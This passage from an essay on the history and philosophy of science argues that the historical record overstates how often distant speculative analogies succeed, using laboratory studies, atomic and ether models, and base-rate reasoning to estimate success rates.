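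Two coders then independently analyzed 16 meetings, four from each laboratory. They counted an analogy whenever a scientist drew on another body of knowledge to explain or change a concept. Simply saying that one thing was like another did not count. They found 99 analogies, 2 to 14 per meeting, and sorted them by how far apart the source and target were and by the speaker's goal.

| Speaker's goal | Same organism | Another organism | Outside biology | Total |
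|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain something | 23 | 20 | 2 | 45 |
| Form a hypothesis | 3 | 20 | 0 | 23 |
| Design an experiment | 9 | 12 | 0 | 21 |
| Fix an experiment | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 57 | 2 | 99 |

An analogy within one organism might compare how HIV behaves in the body with how it behaves in a test tube. An analogy between organisms might use a gene that biologists understand in clams to guess what a similar gene does in the malaria parasite. The scientists found 31 of the 57 analogies between organisms through homology, usually by searching a computer database for genes with similar sequences.

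Only 2 of the 99 were distant analogies of the sort that people cite from the history of physics. One compared PCR, a method of copying DNA, to a monkey that will eventually type Shakespeare. The speaker meant that if you copy DNA a billion times, you'll probably get something that looks right by chance. Dunbar had two more distant analogies from outside the 16 meetings, and the speakers used all four to explain a concept to colleagues. None of the 23 analogies that helped form a hypothesis was distant.

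But a sample of 23 is small. If one in eight hypothesis-forming analogies in these laboratories came from outside biology, a sample of that size would still include none of them about one time in twenty. Distant analogies could therefore be uncommon rather than absent. They could also matter more in a young field. Dunbar replies that his scientists were developing totally new concepts, so he should have seen plenty of distant analogies if new territory called for them. This only partly answers the objection, because his biologists could compare their genes with thousands of well-studied ones, whereas in 1913 Bohr had no other atom that anybody understood.

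The scientists rarely remembered the analogies when Dunbar interviewed them after the meetings. His clearest example is a discovery he caught on tape. A researcher was studying two kinds of immune cell in hamsters, one that caused disease in the heart and one that caused it in the joints. He expected to find each kind only in the organ it attacked, but he found both kinds in both places. During the meeting, his colleagues worked out that a cell must enter an organ by one mechanism and start the disease by another. Everybody had previously assumed a single mechanism. They used several analogies along the way, all to the same organism or to other organisms, and extended the new model to a human disease.

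Dunbar asked the researcher one week later, and again after one, three and nine months, how the discovery had happened. The researcher never mentioned the analogies that had come up in the meeting, and he forgot that his colleagues had done part of the reasoning. Dunbar says that without the tape, much of the thinking would have gone unrecorded.

These forgotten analogies were fruitful, so failure alone doesn't explain why analogies drop out of the record. Scientists seem to forget ordinary analogies whether or not they work, because they stop needing them once they have the result. Vivid, distant analogies have an advantage, since people use them to explain a result to others. Dunbar suspects this is why distant analogies look so important in the history of science, and he was checking whether more of them appeared in the publications of the scientists he studied.

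The record may mislead us about which kinds of analogy help, as well as how often analogies help. Popular histories feature analogies with planets and snakes, while scientists in these laboratories were more likely to compare two genes. *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition* (Dunbar and Blanchette, 2001) adds that scientists often relied on structural similarities, or shared relations, whereas people in many psychology experiments rely on surface resemblance. Even if working scientists' everyday analogies succeed fairly often, that tells us little about loose comparisons between distant fields.

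Dunbar's study can't supply the base rate, because he did not follow the 99 analogies to see which proved fruitful. He also did not report how many of the fruitful and how many of the sterile ones people remembered, and he had no access to analogies that scientists thought of but didn't mention.

### Pictures that never reached print

Some analogies never reach print. In 1932 a German journal accepted Bohr's theory of superconductivity, the disappearance of electrical resistance in some metals at very low temperatures. Bohr proposed that the electrons formed a lattice, like the regular arrangement of atoms in a crystal, and moved through the metal together. After Felix Bloch, a leading expert on electrons in metals, criticised the theory, Bohr withdrew the article in proof. Physicists now explain superconductivity differently.

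Few students who learn about Bohr's planetary atom hear about his lattice, but any estimate of how often his pictures worked has to count both. The lattice is among the better-documented failures, because Bohr was famous and the article had already reached the printer. If a less famous physicist had dropped the same idea after a conversation with Bloch, historians would probably know nothing about it.

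Criticism can also remove a fruitful analogy. In 1925 the physicist Ralph Kronig suggested that the electron spins. Wolfgang Pauli, already an authority on atoms, told him that the idea was interesting but incorrect, and Kronig did not publish it. Samuel Goudsmit and George Uhlenbeck proposed the same thing shortly afterwards and got the credit. The electron is not a ball turning on its axis like the Earth, but it does have a property that physicists still call spin. The analogy survived because two other people thought of it. Nobody knows how many fruitful analogies were lost because the only person who thought of them was discouraged from publishing.

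In 1932 Kronig had an idea about superconductivity similar to Bohr's. He had not published his idea of electron spin, but he published this one and defended it when Bohr and Bloch objected. One historian speculates that his experience with spin had taught him not to trust eminent critics. If so, what happened to the spin analogy helped a much worse one get published.

Published work can still go unnoticed, as Ludvig Lorenz's electrical theory of light did. Some early models of the atom remained known mainly because someone with a later, more successful model mentioned them, as Rutherford did with Nagaoka's Saturnian model.

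### What textbooks leave out

Textbooks have less room than journals and a different aim. Allchin (2004) argues in *Pseudohistory and Pseudoscience* that many stories told in science classes romanticise scientists and oversimplify how they worked, and that selectively chosen facts can make a story misleading even when they are all true.

His main example is an account, written for biology teachers, of how the English physician William Harvey discovered that blood circulates. In this account, Harvey reasons that blood leaves the heart through the arteries and returns through the veins, and therefore predicts that tiny unseen vessels, now called capillaries, must connect the two. Harvey made no such prediction. He wrote that blood percolates through the lungs and is then collected as though from a sponge, and that elsewhere in the body it passes through pores in the flesh. The sponge was an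 unfruitful false analogy, and the account replaces it with the right answer.

The same account mentions another of Harvey's analogies and then passes over it. Many scholars of his day thought that the human body was a small copy of the cosmos. Harvey called the heart the sun of this small world, and the circling planets helped suggest that the blood circles too. Allchin reports that historians agree the comparison was integral to Harvey's reasoning, and that Harvey's book presents it as a further argument for circulation. The retelling shows Harvey testing predictions like a modern scientist. Such a retelling hides a fruitful analogy as well as a sterile one.

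Robert Boyle is in textbooks for his law relating the pressure and volume of a gas. He also believed that certain gems could heal. Allchin explains that Boyle had a reasonable theory of how they did so: a gem traps healthy particles from underground vapours as it crystallises, and rubbing the gem would release them, just as rubbing amber brings out its power to attract small objects. Later study of gems did not support this theory. Boyle published the analogy between gems and amber, but almost nobody who learns his law hears about it.

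Galileo's case matters more, because the failed analogy was central to his argument. He thought the tides were physical proof that the Earth moves. He compared the sea to water carried in a barge, which piles up at one end when the barge slows down. But the moon and sun cause the tides. Allchin imagines a teacher who leaves the tides out of a lesson on Galileo, since the argument was wrong and might confuse the students. The students then can't see why reasonable people doubted Galileo, and come away thinking he was right about everything.

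Allchin picked these cases to make his point and did not count how often textbooks make such omissions. The cases do show how the omission happens. It is probably common, because a textbook author who has two pages for Galileo will use them for what students need to know.

Philosophers and psychologists then choose among the stories that readers already recognise. Dunbar notes that writers on creativity like to cite Rutherford's solar system and Kekulé's snake, neither of which belongs on a list of false analogies that caused discoveries. He adds that when the psychologist Keith Holyoak and the philosopher Paul Thagard listed the most important scientific analogies of the past 2,000 years, they found very few distant ones, which make up a larger share of the popular examples.

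### How large the distortion can be

Suppose scientists try 1,000 analogies of some kind, of which 20 are fruitful and 980 are sterile, a success rate of 2%. If people remember half of the fruitful ones and 1% of the sterile ones, they remember 10 fruitful analogies and about 10 sterile ones. Anyone judging from the remembered analogies would conclude that this kind succeeds about half the time.

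The general rule is easiest to write with odds, meaning the number of fruitful analogies for each sterile one:

remembered odds = true odds × (retention rate of the fruitful ÷ retention rate of the sterile)

In the example, the true odds of success are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The retention rates are 50% and 1%, a ratio of 50. Multiplying the true odds by this ratio gives remembered odds of 50 to 49, or roughly even. Someone who knows the ratio can also divide the remembered odds by it to find the true odds.

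| How many times likelier people are to remember a fruitful analogy | True base rate when half of the remembered analogies are fruitful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | about 17% |
| 50 | about 2% |
| 500 | about 0.2% |

Nobody has measured the ratio for scientific analogies, and the 50 in the example is invented. But a ratio that large can arise without any severe filter, because the ratios at successive filters multiply. To become a philosopher's example, an analogy has to be spoken, written down, published, cited, retold and chosen. If a fruitful analogy is 1.92 times as likely as a sterile one to pass each of these six steps, the overall ratio is 1.92 to the sixth power, or about 50. An editor, textbook author or essayist would hardly notice favouring successes by less than two to one.

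Successful analogies can also drop out of the record. Maxwell made a fruitful analogy harder to see when he left the vortices out of his 1865 paper, and Dunbar's hamster researcher forgot his analogies after they had worked. If losses like these outweighed the losses of failed analogies, the record would make analogies look worse than they are. A defender of speculative analogy can fairly point out that the direction of the bias has to be established, and that hidden successes are as hard to count as hidden failures.

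It would be surprising if the passing thoughts that Faraday and Jevons described were more likely to be recorded when they failed than when they succeeded. A scientist has little reason to mention an idea that lasted a week, but one whose idea succeeds at least has an occasion to explain where it came from. The case is less clear for analogies that people worked on for years.

### Failures that people remember well

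Some failed analogies, such as the vortex atom, are famous, and Allchin lists other failed ideas that historians know in detail. Nineteenth-century craniologists, for example, took the principle that an organ's structure reflects its function, which works for much of the body, and applied it to the skull. They concluded that skull size revealed intelligence, and used more than 600 instruments and 5,000 kinds of measurement to pursue the idea. Allchin recommends teaching such episodes because the original reasoning seemed sensible. He also points out that knowing what failed is useful because it stops people from trying it again.

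Faraday's best-known failure is also on record. He was convinced that gravity must be related to electricity, as magnetism had proved to be, and in 1849 he began testing whether falling bodies produced a current. He reported that these early experiments had failed but insisted that his belief was unshaken. About ten years later he tried again, raising and lowering heavy weights in a tall London tower used for making lead shot, and found nothing. He did not suppress this guess, and we can read about it because he was famous.

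In the eighteenth century, failures of this kind affected how physicists worked. Electricity and magnetism both attract and repel, and both have two opposite kinds, so many people reasoned from one to the other. Some announced discoveries that turned out to be false. In 1770 G. W. Schilling reported that magnets attracted the electric eel and weakened it, but later experimenters could not repeat the result. Some physicists concluded that nobody should use an analogy until somebody had demonstrated it. In 1784 the Dutch physicist Jan van Swinden published three volumes on the analogy between electricity and magnetism, arguing that the resemblance was only apparent.

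The German physicist Johann Ritter discovered ultraviolet light in 1801 by looking for a counterpart to infrared, the invisible rays beyond the red end of the spectrum. The same habit led him to claim, falsely, that the Earth has electric poles as well as magnetic ones. His Danish friend Hans Christian Ørsted promoted his work in Paris, but physicists there could not confirm the claim.

The critics were wrong to reject the general analogy, which was sound even though several conclusions drawn from it were false. Anyone who rejects a whole analogy whenever one of its conclusions fails will discard good analogies along with bad ones. In 1820 Ørsted found that an electric current deflects a compass needle, which showed that electricity and magnetism are closely related. Experimenters could have found the effect twenty years earlier, when the invention of the battery let them produce steady currents.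 The French physicist André-Marie Ampère blamed the delay on a theory of Coulomb's, which people had taken as proof that electricity and magnetism could not act on each other.

Newton made a similar mistake with light. He suggested that colours might be vibrations of different lengths, like musical tones, but he turned away from the wave theory because light did not seem to bend round obstacles as sound does. Light does bend round obstacles, but too slightly for him to recognise it.

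These cases limit the survivorship argument because the remembered failures were mostly large. They occupied many people for years, produced many publications or had a famous author, so historians have a good chance of finding them whether or not they succeeded. Suppose researchers developed 100 analogies to that extent, ten of them fruitful, and historians know about nine of the ten and 60 of the 90 failures. The remembered success rate is 9 in 69, or 13%, against a true rate of 10%. This error is small compared with the jump from 2% to 50%.

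The problem with the third premise therefore depends on what its defenders mean by a speculative analogy. If they mean ideas that come up in conversation, most of the failures are lost, and the famous cases provide almost no evidence of how often such ideas work. If they mean analogies that somebody developed for years, a fair number of the failures are still on record, but defenders usually leave them off their lists. Better archives would not correct that omission, because anyone who cites Maxwell and Bohr could also cite Boyle's gems, Galileo's barge and Ritter's electric poles, which are already published.

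## Which analogies should be counted

Defenders of speculative analogy claim that Maxwell's and Bohr's analogies are typical, but nobody can check this until they say which analogies they are counting. A defender and a critic who count different sets of analogies can give different base rates and both be right.

### Choices that change the answer

The first decision is whether to count passing remarks, published models, or whole research programmes, in which many people develop one idea for years. Kelvin's vortex atom is one research programme, and it was fruitful because it led Tait to his tables of knots. But more than a dozen people worked on vortex atoms, many with their own version. If each version counts separately, the success rate falls unless every one produced something lasting.

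People also make many analogies that they never pursue with a calculation, an experiment or a paper. Bohr developed his electron lattice into a paper that reached the proof stage, but the biologist who compared copying DNA to a monkey typing Shakespeare was only making a point about chance. Counting remarks like that as failures would make analogy look less fruitful than it is, because nobody expected them to produce results.

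The distance between an analogy's source and its target is a matter of degree, and the boundaries between fields change. Georg Ohm applied the mathematics of heat flow to electricity, and students now learn about both in the same physics course. It is fairer to judge distance by the boundaries that existed when the analogy was proposed, because its later success can bring the two fields together and make them seem closer than they were.

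The success rate of analogies can also differ greatly between fields. Biologists have a good reason to expect similar genes to do similar jobs, since many similar genes descend from a common ancestor. Physicists had no such reason to expect atoms to resemble solar systems. A success rate that pools both fields would depend mostly on how many gene comparisons it included.

### Three denominators from the same meetings

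The denominator depends greatly on which analogies are counted. Dunbar recorded 99 analogies in laboratory meetings, of which 23 were meant to form a hypothesis. Only 2 of the 99 were distant analogies, and neither helped form a hypothesis.

Dunbar did not record which analogies proved fruitful, so we have to invent the numerator. We will assume that three did, all among the 23 that helped form a hypothesis.

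| Population | Analogies | Fruitful (invented) | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All analogies | 99 | 3 | 3% |
| Meant to form a hypothesis | 23 | 3 | 13% |
| Distant | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Distant and meant to form a hypothesis | 0 | 0 | none |

The same meetings give a rate of 3%, 13% or zero, and for the last population there is no rate at all.

Even the 99 depends on the definition of analogy. It includes 22 comparisons with earlier experiments in the same laboratory, which many people would call experience rather than analogy, and the 31 that came from looking for similar genes. Without those two groups, 46 are left.

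Judging analogies by the outcomes of whole projects would give a different result again. Dunbar describes the outcomes of ten projects in three of the laboratories, and six led to discoveries or breakthroughs. But he had picked famous laboratories, and a successful project might use dozens of analogies. Crediting all of them with the project's success would make most analogies look fruitful.

### How long to wait

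An analogy that seems unproductive may just need more time. One of Dunbar's ten projects had neither succeeded nor failed when he stopped collecting data, so calling it a failure would have been a guess.

Liston (2017), in *Duhem*, shows that waiting longer can change the verdict on an analogy more than once. Duhem criticised mechanical models but had a favourite analogy himself. In mechanics, work is force multiplied by the distance something moves. Similarly, in a gas, work is pressure multiplied by the change in volume. Duhem wanted to treat many other pairs of quantities like force and position, so that one principle would cover mechanics, heat, chemistry and magnetism. He published more than 1,000 pages on this in 1911.

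Duhem also dismissed theories built on atoms, just before Jean Perrin's experiments on the jittering of tiny particles in liquids persuaded nearly every other physicist that atoms exist. Somebody keeping count in 1915 would probably have counted atomic pictures as fruitful and Duhem's programme as a dead end. But after 1950 the American mathematician Clifford Truesdell and his students followed Duhem's lead and built a rigorous physics of continuous materials that does not try to derive their behaviour from atoms, so a count made in 1975 could include both programmes as fruitful.

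Atomic pictures had changed status again by about 25 years after Perrin's work, when hardly any physicist thought familiar objects could model how atoms behave. The pictures were now considered false, but they were still fruitful, because what they had led to remained.

Waiting longer to judge analogies gives slow ones time to succeed, but it also gives people more time to forget the failures, much as the error in mutual fund averages grew with the length of the record. A reasonable rule is to judge every analogy a fixed period after it was first proposed, say thirty years, and to leave out any proposed more recently than that. Cases that are still unclear by then should go in a separate column.

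A thirty-year period is arbitrary and would miss Truesdell's work, but the right period depends on what the rate is for. Someone who needs results within ten years should use a ten-year rate, which will usually be lower than the thirty-year rate.

### The objection that there is no base rate

A critic could say that so many choices leave no meaningful base rate. Philosophers met this difficulty when trying to justify analogy in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes John Stuart Mill's proposal that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, a further property of one has a 90% chance of belonging to the other. But nobody knows how to count properties, and whoever presents the analogy picks which ones to mention.

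Counting analogies is difficult because it requires deciding which ones are similar. Liston argued in 2000 that physicists may keep using mathematical analogies that nobody can explain, because similar strategies have worked before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the real problem is deciding what counts as a similar strategy. By 2017 Liston was wary of such arguments himself, writing that with history it is "all too often too easy to find a suitable pattern to project", and that even Duhem, an expert historian, had projected the wrong one.

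Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, make the fullest version of this objection, though about theories rather than analogies. Their subject is scientific realism, the view that our best scientific theories are at least roughly true. Its supporters often say that it would be a miracle if false theories predicted things as well as quantum theory does. Magnus and Callender's case against this can be set out in five steps:

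1. Realists infer that a theory is probably true from the fact that it succeeds.
2. How probable this makes it depends on the share of true theories among all the candidates, even if success is a good sign of truth.
3. It is "impossible to count up or even fairly sample" the candidates.
4. Counting only the theories that scientists adopted doesn't help, because scientists adopted them partly for their success.
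5. Anyone who could find the share of true theories independently would not need the argument, and anyone who can't has to assume the answer.

They explain the role of the base rate with a medical test. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and the test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. About 51 people in 1,000 will test positive, and only one of them will be ill. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 2% chance of having the disease, though many people would guess 95%.

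Suppose that one analogy in 1,000 is fruitful, and that every fruitful analogy shows some promising mark, such as reproducing known facts, but so do 5% of the sterile ones. An analogy with the mark then has about a 2% chance of being fruitful. That is about twenty times the original chance, so the mark is worth looking for. But someone who knows only that Maxwell's analogy had the mark, and not the base rate, can't tell whether the chance is 2% or 80%.

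The point about counting applies only partly to analogies. Nobody can list every comparison a physicist thought of, but analogies that people worked on for years often left papers behind. Magnus and Callender add a harder question: "how many theories of Newtonian mechanics were there?" The same question arises for Maxwell's vortex model, which combined gear wheels, spinning fluid and an elastic solid, and could count as one analogy or three. A rule can settle this, for example by counting everything in one published model as one analogy, as long as the same rule applies to successes and failures.

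The warning about adopted theories applies in full to the analogies in textbooks.

The main difference between true theories and fruitful analogies is that truth has no separate sign. Magnus and Callender point out that a sick person eventually shows symptoms, but a true theory merely goes on being true. A fruitful analogy does have a sign, because it leads to a result, method or question that lasts. Historians may disagree about how much credit the analogy deserves, as they do about Maxwell, but they can look at letters and drafts. They can therefore count fruitful analogies without first assuming how many there are.

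Even so, half of the dilemma in the last step still holds. Without the count, we can't tell from Maxwell's and Bohr's analogies how often analogies succeed, and if somebody did have the count, those two would only be entries in it.

Critics of speculative analogy have the same problem. Magnus and Callender examine the opposite argument, that today's theories are probably false because many successful past theories were. The philosopher Larry Laudan had guessed that there were six of these for each successful theory that was true. Magnus and Callender reply that this ratio could arise because most past theories were false, whether or not success is a good sign of truth. Likewise, a list of failed analogies, such as Boyle's gems and Galileo's barge, doesn't give a failure rate unless we also know how many analogies succeeded over the same range.

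### Counting smaller populations

Magnus and Callender think a debate that relies on base rates can be productive when people can find the base rate by independent means. Their example is the discovery of the W particle, which carries one of the basic forces. Physicists had to know how often other collisions would produce events that looked like a W, and they could work that out from theories they had tested separately. Magnus and Callender also say the difference between a sweeping argument and a specific one is a matter of degree.

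Several philosophers have since replied by narrowing the population. *Does the miracle argument embody a base rate fallacy?* concedes the objection for explanations of a single theory's success, but argues that it does not apply to the pattern of successes among competing theories. For analogies, this suggests choosing one question and collecting every picture proposed as an answer. For example, a list of the models of the atom published between 1867 and 1913 would include Kelvin's vortices, Nagaoka's rings and Bohr's orbits, and it would be fairly clear what belonged on it.

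Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, defends using the past success rate of a whole research field as a new theory's chance of success when nothing else is known about the theory. He admits that people have to decide what counts as a theory, a success and a field, and that small samples leave a lot of room for opinion, but he points out that a rough range may be enough. The same is true of analogies, since someone deciding whether to pursue one may only need to know whether the rate is nearer 1% or 30%.

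One critic asked Nyström's side to imagine weather forecasters in ancient Greece who had been somewhat successful. Would anyone trust a new forecaster just because she also talked about the weather? Nyström answers that a person with specific information about the new forecaster should use it, but has to say what it is, not just that she might be different. I think this is right, and it applies to both sides in the debate about analogies. Defenders who say that a new analogy is better than the average past one, and critics who say it is worse, have to point to something that makes it so.

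Another reply, from Henderson (2017) in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, is that the medical example assumes a random draw from the population, which nobody can assume for theories. Scientists don't pick analogies to work on at random either, so the rate should be higher among the analogies they pursue than among all those that anybody thought of. But Nyström notes that knowing scientists choose well doesn't establish how high the rate is, because this kind of defence leaves out how low the rate was before they chose.

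Counting a narrower set of analogies leaves a smaller sample, and two distant analogies in sixteen meetings are too few to show much. Even if half of all distant analogies helped form hypotheses, there would be a one-in-four chance that neither of two did. The conclusion also covers less, because a rate for models of the atom may not hold for models of the mind. And whoever chooses the set can include an analogy already known to have succeeded. Models of the atom are an appealing set to count partly because Bohr's is among them, so a fair count would define the set before looking at how the analogies turned out. According to Nyström, Dyck (2023) expects in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy* that a set of theories both sides accept would be hard to find, but suggests that this kind of analysis may still be the best option available.

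### Distant analogies that somebody pursued

The population that best fits the argument from history is distant analogies that somebody pursued. Maxwell and Bohr belong to it, since both borrowed from another field and worked extensively on what they borrowed. The argument recommends spending time and money on speculative analogies, so the useful figure is how often doing so has been fruitful.

Counting every analogy that anyone made would bury the ones people took seriously under thousands of remarks, and most of the failures would be unrecoverable. Counting near analogies would inflate the success rate. Comparing two genes is probably much more reliable than comparing an atom to the solar system, so the success of near analogies shouldn't be treated as evidence that distant ones work.

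The count should include analogies that were distant and loosely supported at the start, even those that turned out to be true. Although the argument is about false analogies that helped, someone choosing what to work on can see that an analogy is distant and loosely supported but can't yet know whether it is false.

A better objection is that analogies people pursued had already passed one filter. Faraday rejected most of his ideas before doing any work on them, so the success rate among those he pursued would be too high for those he rejected. Anyone using the rate therefore has to ask whether the new analogy has survived as much criticism as the old ones had when work on them began. If it hasn't, the rate is at best an upper limit.

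Distant analogies that scientists pursued are also rare, and Dunbar's sixteen meetings contain none. Anyone who wants to count them will have to search many more years and laboratories than he did, and will depend mostly on written records.

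## Ways of estimating the share of fruitful analogies

Researchers can estimate how often distant analogies succeed by listing every published answer to one scientific question, drawing random samples from the scientific literature, or reading one scientist's notebooks. They can also use a success rate from a field that keeps better records, such as drug testing. Each of these methods misses some failures.

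### Thirteen pictures of the atom

Atomic structure is a good subject for compiling a full list of analogies, because few physicists worked on it. Kragh (2010), in *Before Bohr*, reviews theories of atomic structure from the nineteenth century up to 1913, and notes that only one of the 92 invited papers at an international physics congress in 1900 dealt explicitly with the subject. A physicist's blog post, *The gallery of failed atomic models, 1903-1913*, describes eight of the later models, drawing on the original papers.

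The table below combines the two sources for the years 1903 to 1913. It includes every picture that added something new about the atom's parts or the rules they follow, but not refinements such as Hendrik Lorentz's version of Thomson's atom. "Clear" means the picture led to a lasting result about atoms. "Disputed" means something lasting followed, but the picture may not deserve the credit.

| Proposer | Picture of the atom | What came of it | Lasting result |
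|---|---|---|---|
| Lenard, 1903 | Pairs of opposite charges in mostly empty space | Little influence | None |
| Lodge, 1903 | Positive and negative electrons packed together | Nobody found the positive electrons | None |
| Thomson, 1904 | Rings of electrons inside a positive sphere | Linked the periodic table to electron arrangements | Disputed |
| Nagaoka, 1904 | Electrons circling a heavy centre like Saturn's rings | Out of use by 1908, though Rutherford cited it | Disputed |
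| Rayleigh, 1906 | Electrons merged into a fluid | Wrong frequencies for spectral lines | None |
| Jeans, 1906 | Electrons with inner parts that vibrate | No formula for spectral lines | None |
| Schott, 1906 | Electrons that slowly expand | No formula for spectral lines | None |
| Haas, 1910 | One electron on the surface of Thomson's sphere | First use of Planck's constant in atomic structure | Disputed |
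| Stark, 1910 | Tiny magnets joined in a ring | Forgotten after about 1914 | None |
| Rutherford, 1911 | A heavy charge at the centre | The nucleus | Clear |
| Nicholson, 1911 | Rings of electrons round a tiny centre | Angular momentum in whole units of h/2π | Disputed |
| Thomson, 1913 | Attraction confined to tubes inside the atom | Lost out to Bohr's atom | None |
| Bohr, 1913 | A solar system with only certain orbits | Quantum mechanics | Clear |

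Two of the thirteen have a clear result, which is 15%. Counting the disputed ones as well makes six, or 46%.

Thomson's atom shows why some cases are hard to settle. *Early Atomic Models* (Baily, 2012) traces its mathematics to Maxwell's 1857 essay on the rings of Saturn. Maxwell calculated whether the particles in a ring, if given a small push, would wobble about their places or fly off. In 1882 Thomson used the same method on vortices and found that up to six could circle in a stable ring, but seven could not.

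Thomson also knew of an 1878 experiment in which Alfred Mayer stuck magnetised needles into corks and floated them under a bar magnet. The needles arranged themselves into regular polygons, and new rings formed inside the old ones as he added more needles. Thomson's 1904 model of the atom had electrons in place of the needles. By his calculations, atoms with 39, 58 and 80 electrons would have the same four inner rings, so they should behave alike chemically. This was a rough explanation of why similar elements recur in the periodic table. Chemists still explain the table by the arrangement of electrons, but they use the outermost electrons rather than the inner ones.

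By 1910 experiments had confirmed many of the model's predictions about how thin materials scatter electrons. One Cambridge physicist thought his experiments brilliantly confirmed Thomson's theory of scattering, but they implied that an aluminium atom has 85 electrons, when it has 13.

Thomson's own calculation in 1906 did the most damage to the picture. He had assumed that every atom contained thousands of electrons, but scattering experiments led him to a number close to the atomic weight. The positive sphere, which he had treated as weightless, therefore had to carry nearly all of the mass. Light atoms also became unstable, because they had too few electrons to form crowded rings, which last because six electrons sharing a ring can radiate far less energy than a single electron does. The electron count was a lasting result, but Kragh says that Thomson's theory of electron scattering made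 almost no use of the positive sphere.

John Nicholson believed that ordinary matter had evolved from four simple elements that still existed by themselves in the stars, and he calculated the light they would give off. He predicted a line in the light of the sun's corona at 637.48 nanometres, and astronomers found one at 637.46. He also predicted a line in the light of nebulae, which observers soon found. But his star elements do not exist, and physicists later traced the coronal line to iron atoms that had lost nine electrons. In 1912 he proposed that an atom's angular momentum changes only by whole multiples of h/2π, the year before Bohr used a similar rule. According to Kragh, Bohr found Nicholson's theory interesting and disturbingly similar to his own ideas. It is unclear how much Bohr took from it.

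### How complete the list is

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and counting how many of a second catch are marked. The same method can estimate the number of published atomic models from two lists. Kragh covers 11 of the 13 known models and the blog post covers 9, with 7 in both. If the lists were independent, the total would be about 11 × 9 / 7, or 14, so about one published model would be missing. But both authors were more likely to include well-known physicists, so the lists aren't independent and more than one model is probably missing.

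A list of published analogies also leaves out those people kept to themselves. The American chemist Gilbert Lewis worked out a cubical model of the atom in 1902 but didn't publish it until 1916. Atoms aren't cubes, but in the same paper he proposed that two atoms bond by sharing a pair of electrons, which chemists still teach. The table's date range therefore excludes a false picture that proved fruitful.

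Changing the date range affects the rate more than a few missing entries do. Kragh describes about fourteen more pictures from 1828 to 1902, none with a clear result about atoms. Karl Pearson proposed in 1885 that atoms were pulsating spheres in the ether, and in 1891 that they were points from which ether squirted into space. He worked out the mathematics in detail, but hardly anybody took an interest. Kelvin's vortex atom led to results in other fields, including Tait's work on knots and what the University of Virginia's *Models of the Atom* calls Kelvin's law of fluids, which says that the circulation around a vortex stays constant. With these fourteen included, 2 of 27 pictures gave clear results, or 7%.

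The longer list also shows the same analogy failing several times before it worked. Gustav Fechner compared the atom to the solar system in 1828, and Ludvig Colding did so in an unpublished note of 1854. By 1871 Wilhelm Weber had described electrical particles revolving around a heavy one, and Jean Perrin made the comparison in 1901. None of these versions was fruitful by itself, and the analogy succeeded only after Bohr took it up in 1913. The planetary atom's success rate is therefore one in five if each version counts as a separate attempt, but one in one if they all count as a single analogy.

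Bohr knew about the nucleus, Planck's constant and a formula for hydrogen's light, none of which Fechner had. Whether the analogy was fruitful therefore depended partly on the state of physics when somebody tried it, and a single success rate for "the planetary analogy" doesn't show this.

### Mechanical pictures of the ether

Most of the thirteen atomic models were not distant analogies. Thomson's, Nagaoka's and Bohr's clearly were, but three is a very small sample. Nineteenth-century models of the ether are a better source because nearly all of them borrowed from solids, fluids or machinery.

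Side-to-side vibrations like those of light can pass through a solid but not through the body of an ordinary liquid, so several physicists treated the ether as an elastic solid. But a solid also carries compression waves, which nobody found in light. In 1839 the Irish physicist James MacCullagh imagined a substance that, unlike any ordinary solid, resists only twisting. *What can Physics learn from Continuum Mechanics* notes that his equations correspond to those Maxwell found for empty space by another route more than twenty years later.

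Falconer says that Maxwell's theory still had unresolved problems when he died in 1879, and that his followers struggled to understand it. Several of them built new mechanical models. According to a version of Edmund Whittaker's history of ether theories on the site Superphysics, Kelvin first pictured magnetism using an ordinary elastic solid. That didn't work for materials that respond differently to magnets, so he switched to a substance of MacCullagh's type.

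| Model | Familiar source | What came of it | Lasting result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, 1830s | An elastic solid | Methods that engineers still use for solids | Disputed |
| MacCullagh, 1839 | A solid that resists only twisting | Equations that matched Maxwell's later ones | Disputed |
| Stokes, 1840s | A jelly, stiff to fast vibrations but able to flow | Little that lasted | None |
| Maxwell, 1861–62 | Vortices and idle wheels | The displacement current | Clear |
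| FitzGerald, 1885 | Brass wheels joined by rubber bands | A demonstration of Maxwell's theory | None |
| Kelvin, 1887 | A fluid full of tiny vortices, the "vortex sponge" | Little that lasted | None |
| Kelvin, about 1890 | A medium that resists rotation as a gyroscope does | Little that lasted | None |
| Larmor, 1893 | MacCullagh's ether, adapted to electricity | The electron as a unit of matter and charge | Disputed |

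One of the eight cases (about 13%) has a clear result, and adding the three disputed ones makes four (50%). Joseph Larmor's case could be counted either way. Bordoni reports in *Beyond Electromagnetic and Mechanical World-views* that Larmor based his theory of electricity on an elastic ether in 1893 and introduced the electron in 1894. But Thomson found the particle in 1897 through cathode-ray experiments that didn't require an elastic ether.

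This list is less complete than the atomic one. Whittaker's history refers to "many mechanical schemes" for electricity and light, and the eight here are among the best known. *Bohmian trajectories and the ether* says that physicists spent much effort on detailed mechanical models, then discarded the ether because it played no useful role. After that, nobody had much reason to catalogue the obscure models.

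### Choosing a question because somebody answered it

The three distant atomic analogies and the eight ethers make eleven analogies, of which two (Bohr's and Maxwell's) have clear results. That is 18%, or 64% if the five disputed ones are counted as successes. But Bohr and Maxwell are the reason for looking at these two questions, so each set was certain to include a success.

Geneticists have the same problem when they study inherited diseases. They often find a family because one child is ill, so the share of ill children in the families they find is too high. One standard correction leaves out the child who led them to the family and counts only the brothers and sisters. The same correction here leaves out Bohr and Maxwell. Of the remaining nine analogies, none has a clear result and five are disputed.

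Zero in nine doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The largest rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For nine failures this comes to 28%. The table gives the bound for other numbers.

| Cases with no success | Highest rate compatible with them (95% bound) |
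|---|---|
| 4 | about 53% |
| 9 | about 28% |
| 59 | about 5% |
| 299 | about 1% |

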